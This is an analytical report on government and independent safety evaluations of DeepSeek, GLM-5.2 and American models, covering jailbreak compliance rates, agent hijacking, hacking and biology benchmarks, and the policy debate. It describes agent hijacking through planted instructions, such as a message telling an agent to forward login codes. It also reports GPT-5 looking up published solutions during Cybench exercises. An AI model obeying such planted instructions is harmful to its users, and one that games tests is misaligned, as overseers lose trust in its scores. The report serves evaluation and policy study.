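NIST's summary does not include the number of requests, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for either rate. Chance is still very unlikely to explain a gap this wide. If CAISI had used only ten requests, for example, R1-0528 might have answered nine and an American model one. If the two models were equally likely to answer, a split at least that uneven would come up about once in 900 tests.

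A more serious uncertainty is how CAISI chose the jailbreak. NIST refers to "a common jailbreaking technique", which suggests that every model faced the same one. OpenAI and Anthropic can train new models to resist a well-known jailbreak and can block it on their servers, so a low score might show mainly that they had already defended against that technique. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective. If it did something similar in 2025, the 8% is stronger evidence, because the American models would have resisted the most effective jailbreak in a set.

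A determined attacker should expect to succeed more often than the 8% CAISI measured for the US models. Eight months earlier, Cisco's automated search had jailbroken GPT-4o on 86% of requests. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were newer and probably harder to jailbreak, but CAISI's result mostly applies to people who copy a known prompt and give up if it fails, and R1-0528 would help nearly all of them.

The requests in the evaluation were overtly criminal in purpose, which made them the easiest kind for a model to recognise. Many questions about hacking or biology have legitimate uses if the person leaves the purpose out, so the American models would probably have answered more than 8% of requests from someone who hid their intentions. In Anthropic's test, the two Claude models answered about half of the expert-level questions on biological weapons without any jailbreak.

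NIST's summary also doesn't give R1-0528's compliance rate for direct requests, so it is unclear how much the jailbreak raised the model's score. Other tests of the same model suggest very different baselines. It gave harmful answers to 30% of FlagEval's plain requests but answered 20 of Anthropic's 24 questions. Most users would have needed the jailbreak if the baseline for CAISI's requests was near the lower figure, but not if it was near the higher one.

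CAISI's grading method may explain part of the difference between its results and those of other jailbreak tests. NIST reports the share of requests to which a model "responded", and a response can be vague or wrong. R1-0528 scored only 39.6% on FlagEval's jailbreak prompts, where the grader considered the quality of the answer. Ticong describes DeepSeek's outputs as detailed but gives no examples. By 2026, CAISI was measuring the amount of relevant detail separately, reasoning that a jailbroken model may reply without providing anything useful.

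### The American open-weight model

The result for gpt-oss bears on whether R1-0528's score was simply the price of releasing a model's weights. NIST's summary does not give gpt-oss a separate rate, but the published average sets a limit. If the 8% is a plain average over all four American models, and the other three never complied, then gpt-oss complied with

4 × 8% = 32%

of the requests at most. Its true rate was probably lower, since the other models are unlikely to have refused everything. CAISI's full report confirms that gpt-oss, unlike the DeepSeek models, did not help with a majority of the requests.

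Anyone can run either gpt-oss or R1 without a filter, so gpt-oss's much lower compliance rate probably comes from its training. This result shows that a developer can release a capable model's weights without leaving it vulnerable to common jailbreaks. The protection is limited, since people who host the model themselves can still remove its refusals, as NIST acknowledges in the GLM-5.2 assessment.

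### Attacks on the user

The most alarming ratio in NIST's announcement concerns a different problem, agent hijacking. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as reading email or running programs. NIST describes hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that the agent will read. For example, when a user asks an agent to summarise the day's messages, one message might tell it to forward the user's login codes to a stranger, and a hijacked agent would do so.

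Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models tested, GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI ran these tests in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. NIST's summary gives only this ratio, not the rates themselves. R1-0528's average rate cannot exceed 100%, so the American average was at most about 8%, but both could have been much lower.

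Press accounts of the full report give some of the underlying rates. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model wrote none. The gap between DeepSeek and gpt-oss was apparently smaller, since CAISI found only that gpt-oss was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model.

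Hijacking differs from jailbreaking in that the model follows somebody else's instructions, and the user is the victim rather than the attacker. A company that wants an agent to handle its customers' email has good reason to worry about the hijacking result. A person looking for a model that will help with a crime gains nothing from this weakness and would risk losing control of their own agent.

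Some commentary confused agent hijacking with compliance with malicious requests. FDD, a Washington think tank, wrote in *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) that testers could easily get DeepSeek's models to comply with "overtly malicious user queries", and gave stealing passwords and running malware as examples. In the evaluation, hijacked agents did these things to users who had asked for something harmless.

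### How well the models could hack

CAISI also measured whether the models could carry out hacking tasks, which DeepSeek's own safety report had not done. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, gives the exact scores and compares a newer Chinese model with the models from the September evaluation.

| Benchmark | What it covers | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
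|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6% | 66.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% | 44.6% | 25.4% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 86.9% | 78.8% | 71.2% | 79.3% | 81.3% | 72.6% |

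Cybench consists of 40 exercises in which a model must break into a system, or crack a code, to find a hidden string called a flag. GPT-5's lead of 33.5 points over V3.1 equals about 13 exercises. Opus 4 led V3.1 by less than 7 points, or about three exercises, which could easily be due to chance. The large gap on Cybench is therefore between GPT-5 and the other models. On CVE-Bench, by contrast, both GPT-5 and Opus 4 were far ahead of every open-weight model.

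When NIST analysed transcripts of the Cybench exercises, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had improperly looked up a published solution online, and none for Opus 4, R1 or R1-0528. If each case had earned GPT-5 full credit for one exercise, losing that credit would lower its score by 7.5 points, to 66%, which would still be well ahead.

NIST's headline claim is that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 in software engineering and hacking. This figure is relative and varies by benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 12 points higher than V3.1, which means it solved 22% more tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84% more. The headline therefore understates the gap in hacking, which matters most for misuse.

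The original R1 solved only about one exercise in six, but R1-0528 solved more than twice as many four months later. Clark had reported a similar jump on one of Anthropic's hacking exercises. The original R1 was already willing to help with most cyberattack requests, according to Zhou and colleagues, so its limited ability was probably a larger obstacle to misuse than its refusals, and the update reduced that obstacle.

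Among the open-weight models, gpt-oss beat all three DeepSeek models on both hacking tests. R1-0528 would more readily help a user with hacking, but gpt-oss might give better help if the user could get around its refusals.

On the science benchmark GPQA, R1-0528 scored slightly higher than Opus 4 and came within six points of GPT-5. CAISI scored the original R1 at 72.6%, close to the 71.5% that DeepSeek had reported. General scientific knowledge therefore did not separate R1-0528 from the American models, though GPQA asks multiple-choice questions and does not test whether a model can plan or troubleshoot laboratory work. R1-0528 was far behind Claude on Anthropic's long biological tasks, and in CAISI's evaluation it was furthest behind on the tests that required many steps.

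Even the hacking exercises differ from real attacks, because each has a known solution and there are no defenders to notice the model and respond. CAISI did not measure uplift, which is how much a model's help improves an attacker's abilities.

### How Washington used the results

President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the administration had ordered this comparison. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

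Lutnick described DeepSeek as "far behind", which the scores support for hacking but not for science. FDD took the same evaluation as a warning that China was catching up. It stressed that DeepSeek was almost level with the American models in science and mathematics and had improved quickly despite US limits on chip exports, and it concluded that those limits should be tightened.

In Congress, the report became an argument for keeping DeepSeek off official devices. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models, and quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped it would win more support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The jailbreak result has little to do with that bill, since few of its supporters are likely to worry about civil servants asking R1 for malware.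 The hijacking result is more relevant, because attackers could hijack a DeepSeek agent that an official was using.

CAISI's researchers were more cautious than the politicians. According to Daily Security Review, they called the findings preliminary and limited to the domains tested, and said later work should cover more subjects and more ways of deploying the models. NIST's announcement includes none of these caveats.

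### Hartford's objections

The harshest criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, who called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American ones that have had a lot of safety training. The dispute is mostly about what the finding means and whether CAISI presented it fairly.

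The scores in the table above all come from public benchmarks. CAISI probably kept its jailbreak and hijacking test sets private, as it did in 2026, so the complaint that it used private benchmarks, which nobody else can reproduce, applies more to those results. Outsiders have to take the 94% on trust, but they have less need to trust CAISI about the general finding, because DeepSeek, Cisco and Scale AI all got high rates for R1 using different requests.

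Hartford also objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, whose inclusion would have shown that weak safeguards are common among open models and not peculiar to DeepSeek. CAISI did test the open model gpt-oss, which performed much better than DeepSeek's models. Hartford mentions gpt-oss only to call it "hilariously easy to jailbreak", without giving evidence or telling readers that CAISI had tested it. CAISI's result and Hartford's claim are compatible if Hartford meant prompts written specially for gpt-oss, since CAISI used common ones.

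But comparing DeepSeek with a single American open-weight model can't show how unusual it is, and earlier tests that included Llama gave conflicting results. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, but far better than R1 on Scale AI's weapons prompts. Hartford is right that adding Llama and Mistral would have made the evaluation more informative, though it might not have made DeepSeek look typical.

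The essay attributes the jailbreak result to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, which fits what DeepSeek has published about R1's training. The weakness doesn't seem very expensive to fix. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had fixed it in the distilled models with a short round of extra training, and Ticong notes that Huawei and Zhejiang University have produced a version of the full model, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

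Hartford makes a good case that the announcement was political. Lutnick's statement reads as promotion of American industry, and NIST's list of key findings leaves out how close the models were in science. The case against the measurements is weaker, because NIST led with the model that was hardest to jailbreak, while a team that wanted only to embarrass DeepSeek could have led with the easiest.

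Hartford mainly accuses NIST of deliberately blurring the risks of DeepSeek's app with those of its weights. The app sends a user's prompts to servers in China, while a person who runs the weights at home sends nothing to anyone. Hartford says readers can check this with a network monitor, and stresses that CAISI found no spyware or hidden back doors in the weights. These points about the app and the weights are correct, and NIST's announcement does not contradict them. But the announcement warns of risks to developers, consumers and national security together, without explaining which way of using the models creates which risk.

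The charge does not affect the jailbreak result, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and did not test the app. Monitoring network traffic can show that a model keeps its user's data private, but not whether it will help that user write malware. Misuse is more worrying when people run the weights themselves. Hartford recommends that developers add a separate model to screen prompts and replies, but this would only protect a business against misuse by its customers.

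Hartford, too, has a stake in the argument, which he discloses. He makes "uncensored" models, including a series called Dolphin, and believes that users should decide what a model does and bear the responsibility for it. Someone with that view is unlikely to see a high compliance rate as a fault. CAISI's comparison leaves out the fact that developers like Hartford were already giving away models built to comply. A person who wanted a model that would not refuse could use one of those instead of R1-0528 with a copied jailbreak.

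## Later tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

Two Chinese open-weight models released in 2026 were better than R1 at refusing openly harmful requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, blocked every direct request in a test by the American research group FAR.AI, but jailbreaks worked on it almost every time. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, refused most malicious hacking requests even when CAISI used jailbreaks. But it never refused to help develop software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

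### V4 Pro with and without jailbreaks

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API with harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities. V4 Pro blocked all the requests when the team asked directly. The team then tried three jailbreaks that took little skill. One worked on every request and the other two on 99.6%. The success rate was at least 98% in every subject.

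FAR.AI's summary does not give the number of requests, but if the 99.6% is a plain share of them, there were at least about 220, because a single failure in a smaller set would have produced a lower figure. A model that answers 2% of direct requests on average would have about a 1% chance of blocking 220 in a row, so the perfect record is unlikely to be luck.

R1 gave harmful answers to over 40% of *Thoughtology*'s plain requests in similar subjects. The two teams used different requests and graders, but a drop from that level to zero probably reflects a real change in the model. The jailbreak results show no similar improvement, as V4 Pro's 98–100% is at least as bad as the 85.9% DeepSeek reported for R1 without its filter.

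The jailbroken V4 Pro also kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues found in jailbroken models is less of a concern here. However, FAR.AI published no scores for the comparison, and performance on ordinary tasks is only indirect evidence of how accurate the model's answers about weapons are.

The results also raise doubts about DeepSeek's filter, which had cut R1's rate of unsafe replies to jailbreaks to 4.3% in the company's own tests. FAR.AI used the official API, so either the jailbreaks got past the filter or the filter did not cover the API.

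V4 Pro's refusals probably depended on whether a request was openly harmful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on hacking exercises, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the testing as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4 Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to work out how a compiled program functions, but it complied after a few repeat attempts.

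### How capable V4 Pro was

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public problems, which developers were less likely to have trained their models on.

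To combine scores from many benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The published ratings rescale θ so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies its odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

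The results behind the eight-month average varied widely by subject. V4 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on two science benchmarks. It trailed by 14 points on hacking exercises and by 16 on PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. In 2025, R1-0528 had also come close to American models on science questions but fallen behind on longer tasks.

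AISI found a smaller gap in short hacking tasks, where V4 Pro did about as well as a leading closed model released five months earlier. It did worse in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it performed below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. At advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

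### The August version of V4 Pro

DeepSeek updated V4 Pro on August 13, 2026, and paid Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, to evaluate the new version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared in late November. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the assessment is 84 pages long and covers 36 evaluations, seven of them on resistance to attack.

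Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer than the April one, but jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses still lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. External guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Because the largest gain was smaller than the largest loss, the guardrails probably didn't fully offset the effect of the jailbreaks in at least one subject.

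On the same terms, the April version would have lost 98 to 100 points in FAR.AI's test. The August version may therefore resist jailbreaks somewhat better, but the evidence is weak because the two teams used different attacks and scoring. In October, Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

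The capability results were less concerning. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five subjects Concordia AI tested. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting.

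DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, so it had an interest in the outcome. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek had agreed not to review, change or block the findings, and Concordia AI states that the fee did not depend on them. The poor jailbreak results make it more believable that DeepSeek did not interfere.

### GLM-5.2's capabilities

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI (2026) found it similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6. That put it about six months behind the leading American models overall and about four months behind in hacking.

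The table compares NIST's scores for GLM-5.2 with those of other models. The Opus 4.6 figures come from CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, which reported scores only as whole numbers.

| Benchmark | What it covers | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Developing exploits for browser flaws | 21.4% | Not given | Not given | 40.7% | 57.2% |
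| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking exercises | 39.3% | 32% | 46% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 73.5% | 72% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 91% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 scored seven points below Opus 4.6 on the hacking exercises, but its own margin of error was about three points, so the gap could be due to chance. CAISI's comparison also uses other hacking benchmarks. AISI reached nearly the same conclusion with its own tests. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, and in the simulated network attack it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

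For these capability tests, CAISI turned off the extra filters on GPT-5.5 and on Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. An ordinary customer would have had the filters on, so they might not have got the same help with hacking.

### Hacking requests with and without a stated purpose

For the refusal tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers without adding a filter, as someone hosting it privately would. The comparison models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, had the same filters as the public versions.

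The first test used 30 requests for help with hacking, including developing exploits, carrying out sabotage and evading security software. CAISI worded each request to state a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both when asked directly and when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. With so few requests, a single answer changes the compliance rate by more than three percentage points, but that is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and R1-0528, which had answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak.

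The second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench. In each, the model starts from a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and works as an agent for up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many turns each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks, but ten are too few to estimate its refusal rate precisely. If it refused 30% of such tasks, it would still get through ten without refusing about 3% of the time. Helping with these tasks is also not necessarily a failure, because security researchers write exploits to show that a flaw is serious, and the tasks gave no criminal purpose. But an attacker can also leave out a criminal purpose, and CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking when the request is not overtly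 malicious.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a similar result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Testers can therefore find that GLM-5.2 refuses most hacking requests or none, depending on whether they state a bad motive in the requests. The widely reported 2025 comparisons of R1 used mostly overtly harmful requests and did not test for this difference.

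The weakness extends beyond one developer. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. K3 was also more capable at these tasks, completing the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, whose score was slightly lower in CAISI's own assessment.

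### Biology questions and the amount of detail

CAISI also tested the models on a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested but many more than the American ones, with or without a jailbreak. Its answers also contained more relevant detail than those of the American models.

To measure detail, CAISI wrote a list of relevant keywords for each question and calculated

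detail = keywords in the reply ÷ keywords on the list

Cisco and CAISI had not separated vague answers from detailed ones in their headline figures for R1 in 2025.

The jailbreaks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 often made its answers less detailed, in both hacking and biology. CAISI does not explain why, but there are at least two possible reasons. A jailbreak may get a model to comply but give only a vague answer, as Nguyen and colleagues found with smaller models. Or a model may decline a plain request while still discussing the subject in general terms and using several of the keywords, but reply more briefly when it detects a jailbreak. In either case, the jailbreak's success rate alone would not have shown the loss of detail.

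Keywords are a crude measure of usefulness, and CAISI states that its biology test does not check accuracy. If a similar test on baking sourdough bread looked for ten terms, such as "starter" and "proving", a reply that used eight of them but got every time and temperature wrong would score 80%, while a short, correct reply that used three would score 30%. The biology result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 said more about sensitive subjects than American models did, but it does not show whether its answers were correct.

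A model with a low compliance rate can also refuse honest users' harmless questions, and CAISI's assessment has no matching score for those. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tests models on both kinds of question, using 542 biology prompts that range from the most dangerous topics to benign ones. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the benign prompts until early November 2026, when its score rose to about 57%. SecureBio tracks models over time because the same hosted model can respond differently on different days. CAISI's comparison with American models dates from mid-2026, so the American models' results may have changed since.

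### Why CAISI called its results a lower bound

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact and tried to get round them only by changing the prompt. Someone with the weights can also remove the refusals, so CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In symbols, if c(m) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when a person uses method m, then

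highest c(m) over all available methods ≥ c(prompting alone)

Customers cannot edit the weights of a hosted model, so prompt-based tests come closer to measuring everything they could do with it. The published gap in biology between GLM-5.2 and the American models therefore probably understates the real gap for someone prepared to modify GLM-5.2.

The caveat matters most where a compliance rate is low. Cisco's 100% for R1 could not have been higher, but V4 Pro refused every direct request and GLM-5.2 refused malicious hacking requests. Those refusals came from the models as their developers released them, and are weak evidence of how modified copies would behave. CAISI did not test modified copies, so it did not measure how much modification would raise the compliance rates or whether it would make the models less capable.

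### What had changed since R1

Not all Chinese or open-weight models answer plain harmful requests as readily as R1 did. V4 Pro, also made by DeepSeek, blocked all such requests in FAR.AI's test. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, although its record in biology was weaker.

Resistance to jailbreaks varied more by developer. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" to them than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, which included DeepSeek V4. FAR.AI's much higher success rate against V4 Pro also suggests that DeepSeek's model is less resistant, but the results are not directly comparable because CAISI used only public jailbreaks. OpenAI's gpt-oss had already shown in 2025 that an open-weight model could resist common jailbreaks fairly well. DeepSeek's weakness therefore seems to come mainly from its own training, and the company had apparently not fixed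 it 15 months after R1.

Resistance to agent hijacking also improved. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on GLM-5.2 and none hijacked it, whereas agents built on R1-0528 had been 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow planted instructions. Attacks written specifically for GLM-5.2 eventually succeeded. It resisted such attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American models.

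The clearest change was the rise in capability. On CAISI's tests, R1-0528 had scored 81.3% on GPQA and 44.6% on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. V4 Pro scored 90.4% and 73.6%, and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and 75.3%. A jailbreak that works on V4 Pro therefore gives access to a much stronger model than one that worked on R1. AISI also found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

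Both developers have since become more cautious about releases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported in December that DeepSeek had published a risk-management framework for future releases. The framework requires DeepSeek to approve a model's hosted service and its open weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with leading closed models. This comparison resembles the "marginal" risk test that experts recommend for open models, and DeepSeek published nothing like it when it released R1.

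## Whether R1 was a refusal-free substitute

R1 was only a partial replacement for the hosted models that refused. It answered most of the hazardous questions that Claude refused and was fairly easy to access, but it did much worse than Claude on long biological tasks. People willing to use a jailbreak already had other compliant models before R1 came out.

To be a refusal-free substitute for hosted models, R1 had to answer requests they refused, answer them about as well as those models would have, and be accessible to the people they refused. How much its release mattered also depends on whether an equally compliant model was already available.

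### Answering what other models refused

Published compliance rates are averages over many requests, but they set a minimum for how often R1 answered requests that another model refused. In the bioweapons test that Clark described to Congress, one Claude model refused 13 of the 24 questions and R1-0528 refused four. Even if all four were among those 13, R1-0528 answered the other nine. The second Claude model refused 12 questions, so R1-0528 answered at least eight of them.

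The same reasoning works for CAISI's jailbreak test, in which NIST reported that R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests and the American models 8%. The American models left 92% unanswered and R1-0528 only 6%, so R1-0528 answered at least

(92 − 6) ÷ 92 ≈ 93%

of what the American models refused. Both calculations assume that every model received the same requests. R1-0528 therefore met the first condition fairly well for people whom Claude or GPT-5 had refused.

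Other hosted models refused less, so their users had less reason to switch to R1. In FlagEval's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers slightly more often than R1-0528. Someone refused by one hosted model may only need to try another, since hosted models still differed widely in 2026. Cisco found that year that multi-turn attacks succeeded 8% of the time against the most resistant of 15 closed models and 88% of the time against the least resistant.

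For some hacking tasks, there were few refusals to avoid. In hacking exercises that Wallace and colleagues ran at OpenAI, the public version of o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. These were competition puzzles with no stated criminal purpose, so the figure is weak evidence of how o3 would respond to openly malicious requests.

Hosted models' refusals stopped some real attackers. In early 2025, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised a Google report on government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries who had used Gemini, mostly as a research assistant. Some tried to get past its safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks and failed. Google also closed accounts linked to misuse, but nobody can cut off a person running downloaded weights in this way.

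### Compliance and capability together

Anthropic's figures for biology show why a refusal rate can't settle whether one model can replace another. R1-0528 answered more questions than Claude but scored much lower on the company's pathogen tasks. A crude way to combine the two results is to multiply them:

combined figure = share of questions answered × score on the tasks

| | R1-0528 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
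|---|---|---|
| Share of weapons questions answered | 83% | about 50% |
| Score on pathogen tasks, out of 100 | about 22 | over 80 |
| Combined figure | about 18 | about 40 |

By this calculation, Claude would be more than twice as useful despite refusing about half of the questions. It stays ahead even with less favorable values for two uncertain inputs. Clark did not specify which Claude 4 model refused 13 questions and which refused 12, but using the higher count lowers Claude's figure to 37. If the lower of the two scores in Anthropic's system card is the right one for Sonnet 4, its combined figure is still about 25.

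This is only an illustration, because the refusal rates and the scores come from different sets of questions. Multiplying them assumes that Claude would refuse the pathogen tasks as often as it refused the weapons questions, and that the requests it refuses are no more important than the ones it answers. The second assumption is probably wrong, since developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests. Someone who needs an answer that Claude refuses to give gets nothing from Claude but may get something from R1.

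A different refusal rate can reverse the order. With the compliance rates from CAISI's jailbreak test, 8% and 94%, and the same pathogen scores, Claude's combined figure falls to about 6 and R1-0528's rises to about 21. Claude stays ahead only if it answers more than about 26% of the requests a person cares about. Ranking the two models therefore requires both the refusal rate and the capability score.

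Multiplication also treats a partly correct answer as partly useful. In a laboratory procedure, one serious mistake can make the rest worthless, so a model that scores 22 may give a beginner almost no help. But a skilled person might need only one fact, and R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one of Anthropic's weapons tests.

Epoch AI argues that low scores on biology tests are more informative than high ones, because a model that does badly probably adds little risk, but one that does well may not be able to help with real laboratory work. On this view, R1-0528's score of 22 is fairly good evidence that it was not dangerous at such tasks, but Sonnet 4's score of 80 is not enough to tell whether Sonnet 4 was.

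R1-0528 came closer to replacing hosted models in other subjects. CAISI found that it scored about the same as Claude Opus 4 on general science questions and 11 points lower on hacking exercises, where GPT-5 scored far above both. R1-0528 was therefore a better substitute for getting explanations than for carrying out long tasks.

### OpenAI's comparison with gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether releasing gpt-oss would give malicious users anything that existing models did not. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and not to refuse requests. They compared it with three open-weight models (R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that did not refuse.

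On the SecureBio tests, R1-0528 came within a few points of the specially trained model. The team also used four biology tests of its own.

| Test | What it covers | Specially trained gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly above R1-0528 | Lower |
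| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished procedures | Clearly higher than all three | Lower |

R1-0528 and the other open-weight models scored close to the specially trained gpt-oss on some tests but clearly below it on the one whose procedures were not online. That gap fits Anthropic's finding that R1 was weaker at practical biological work than expected from its general science scores.

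The comparison probably understates what R1-0528 could do. The OpenAI team did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training or tools, although it used a Perplexity product, apparently built on R1, to estimate the effect of web browsing. A well-funded attacker who trained R1-0528 for biology might have narrowed the gap.

When a model refuses to answer, its test score can badly underestimate its knowledge. The public version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it declined to answer, while the specially trained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Other models in the comparison also refused on this test, so the team used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to score them.

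Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance them much. They also pointed out a weakness in judging a release only by what it adds to existing models. If each new open-weight model is three points better than the last, every release looks harmless by comparison, yet ten of them add 30 points. They therefore recommended also considering a model's absolute danger.

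### Who could reach R1

| Route | Model | Filter | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website or app | Full R1 | Yes | An account |
| DeepSeek's API | Full R1 | Unclear | An account and payment |
| Another company's servers | Usually the full R1 | The company decides | An account and often payment |
| Rented or privately owned servers | Full R1 | None unless the user adds one | Several data-centre chips and some technical skill |
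| An ordinary computer | A distilled version | None unless the user adds one | Enough memory for the chosen size |

DeepSeek's own service was the easiest way to use R1, but its filter caught nearly all of R1's unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts in the company's tests. A person who went there after ChatGPT refused a request might well have been refused again, and would also have left a record of the request with DeepSeek.

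Other companies hosted the full model without DeepSeek's filter, and *Thoughtology* used one of these hosts for its tests. Using such a host was probably the most practical way for someone without specialist skills to get the compliance rates that testers reported. But a host can add its own filter, keep logs and close accounts, as OpenAI or Anthropic can. NIST warns that results from third-party services may differ from its own tests of downloaded weights, especially on safeguards.

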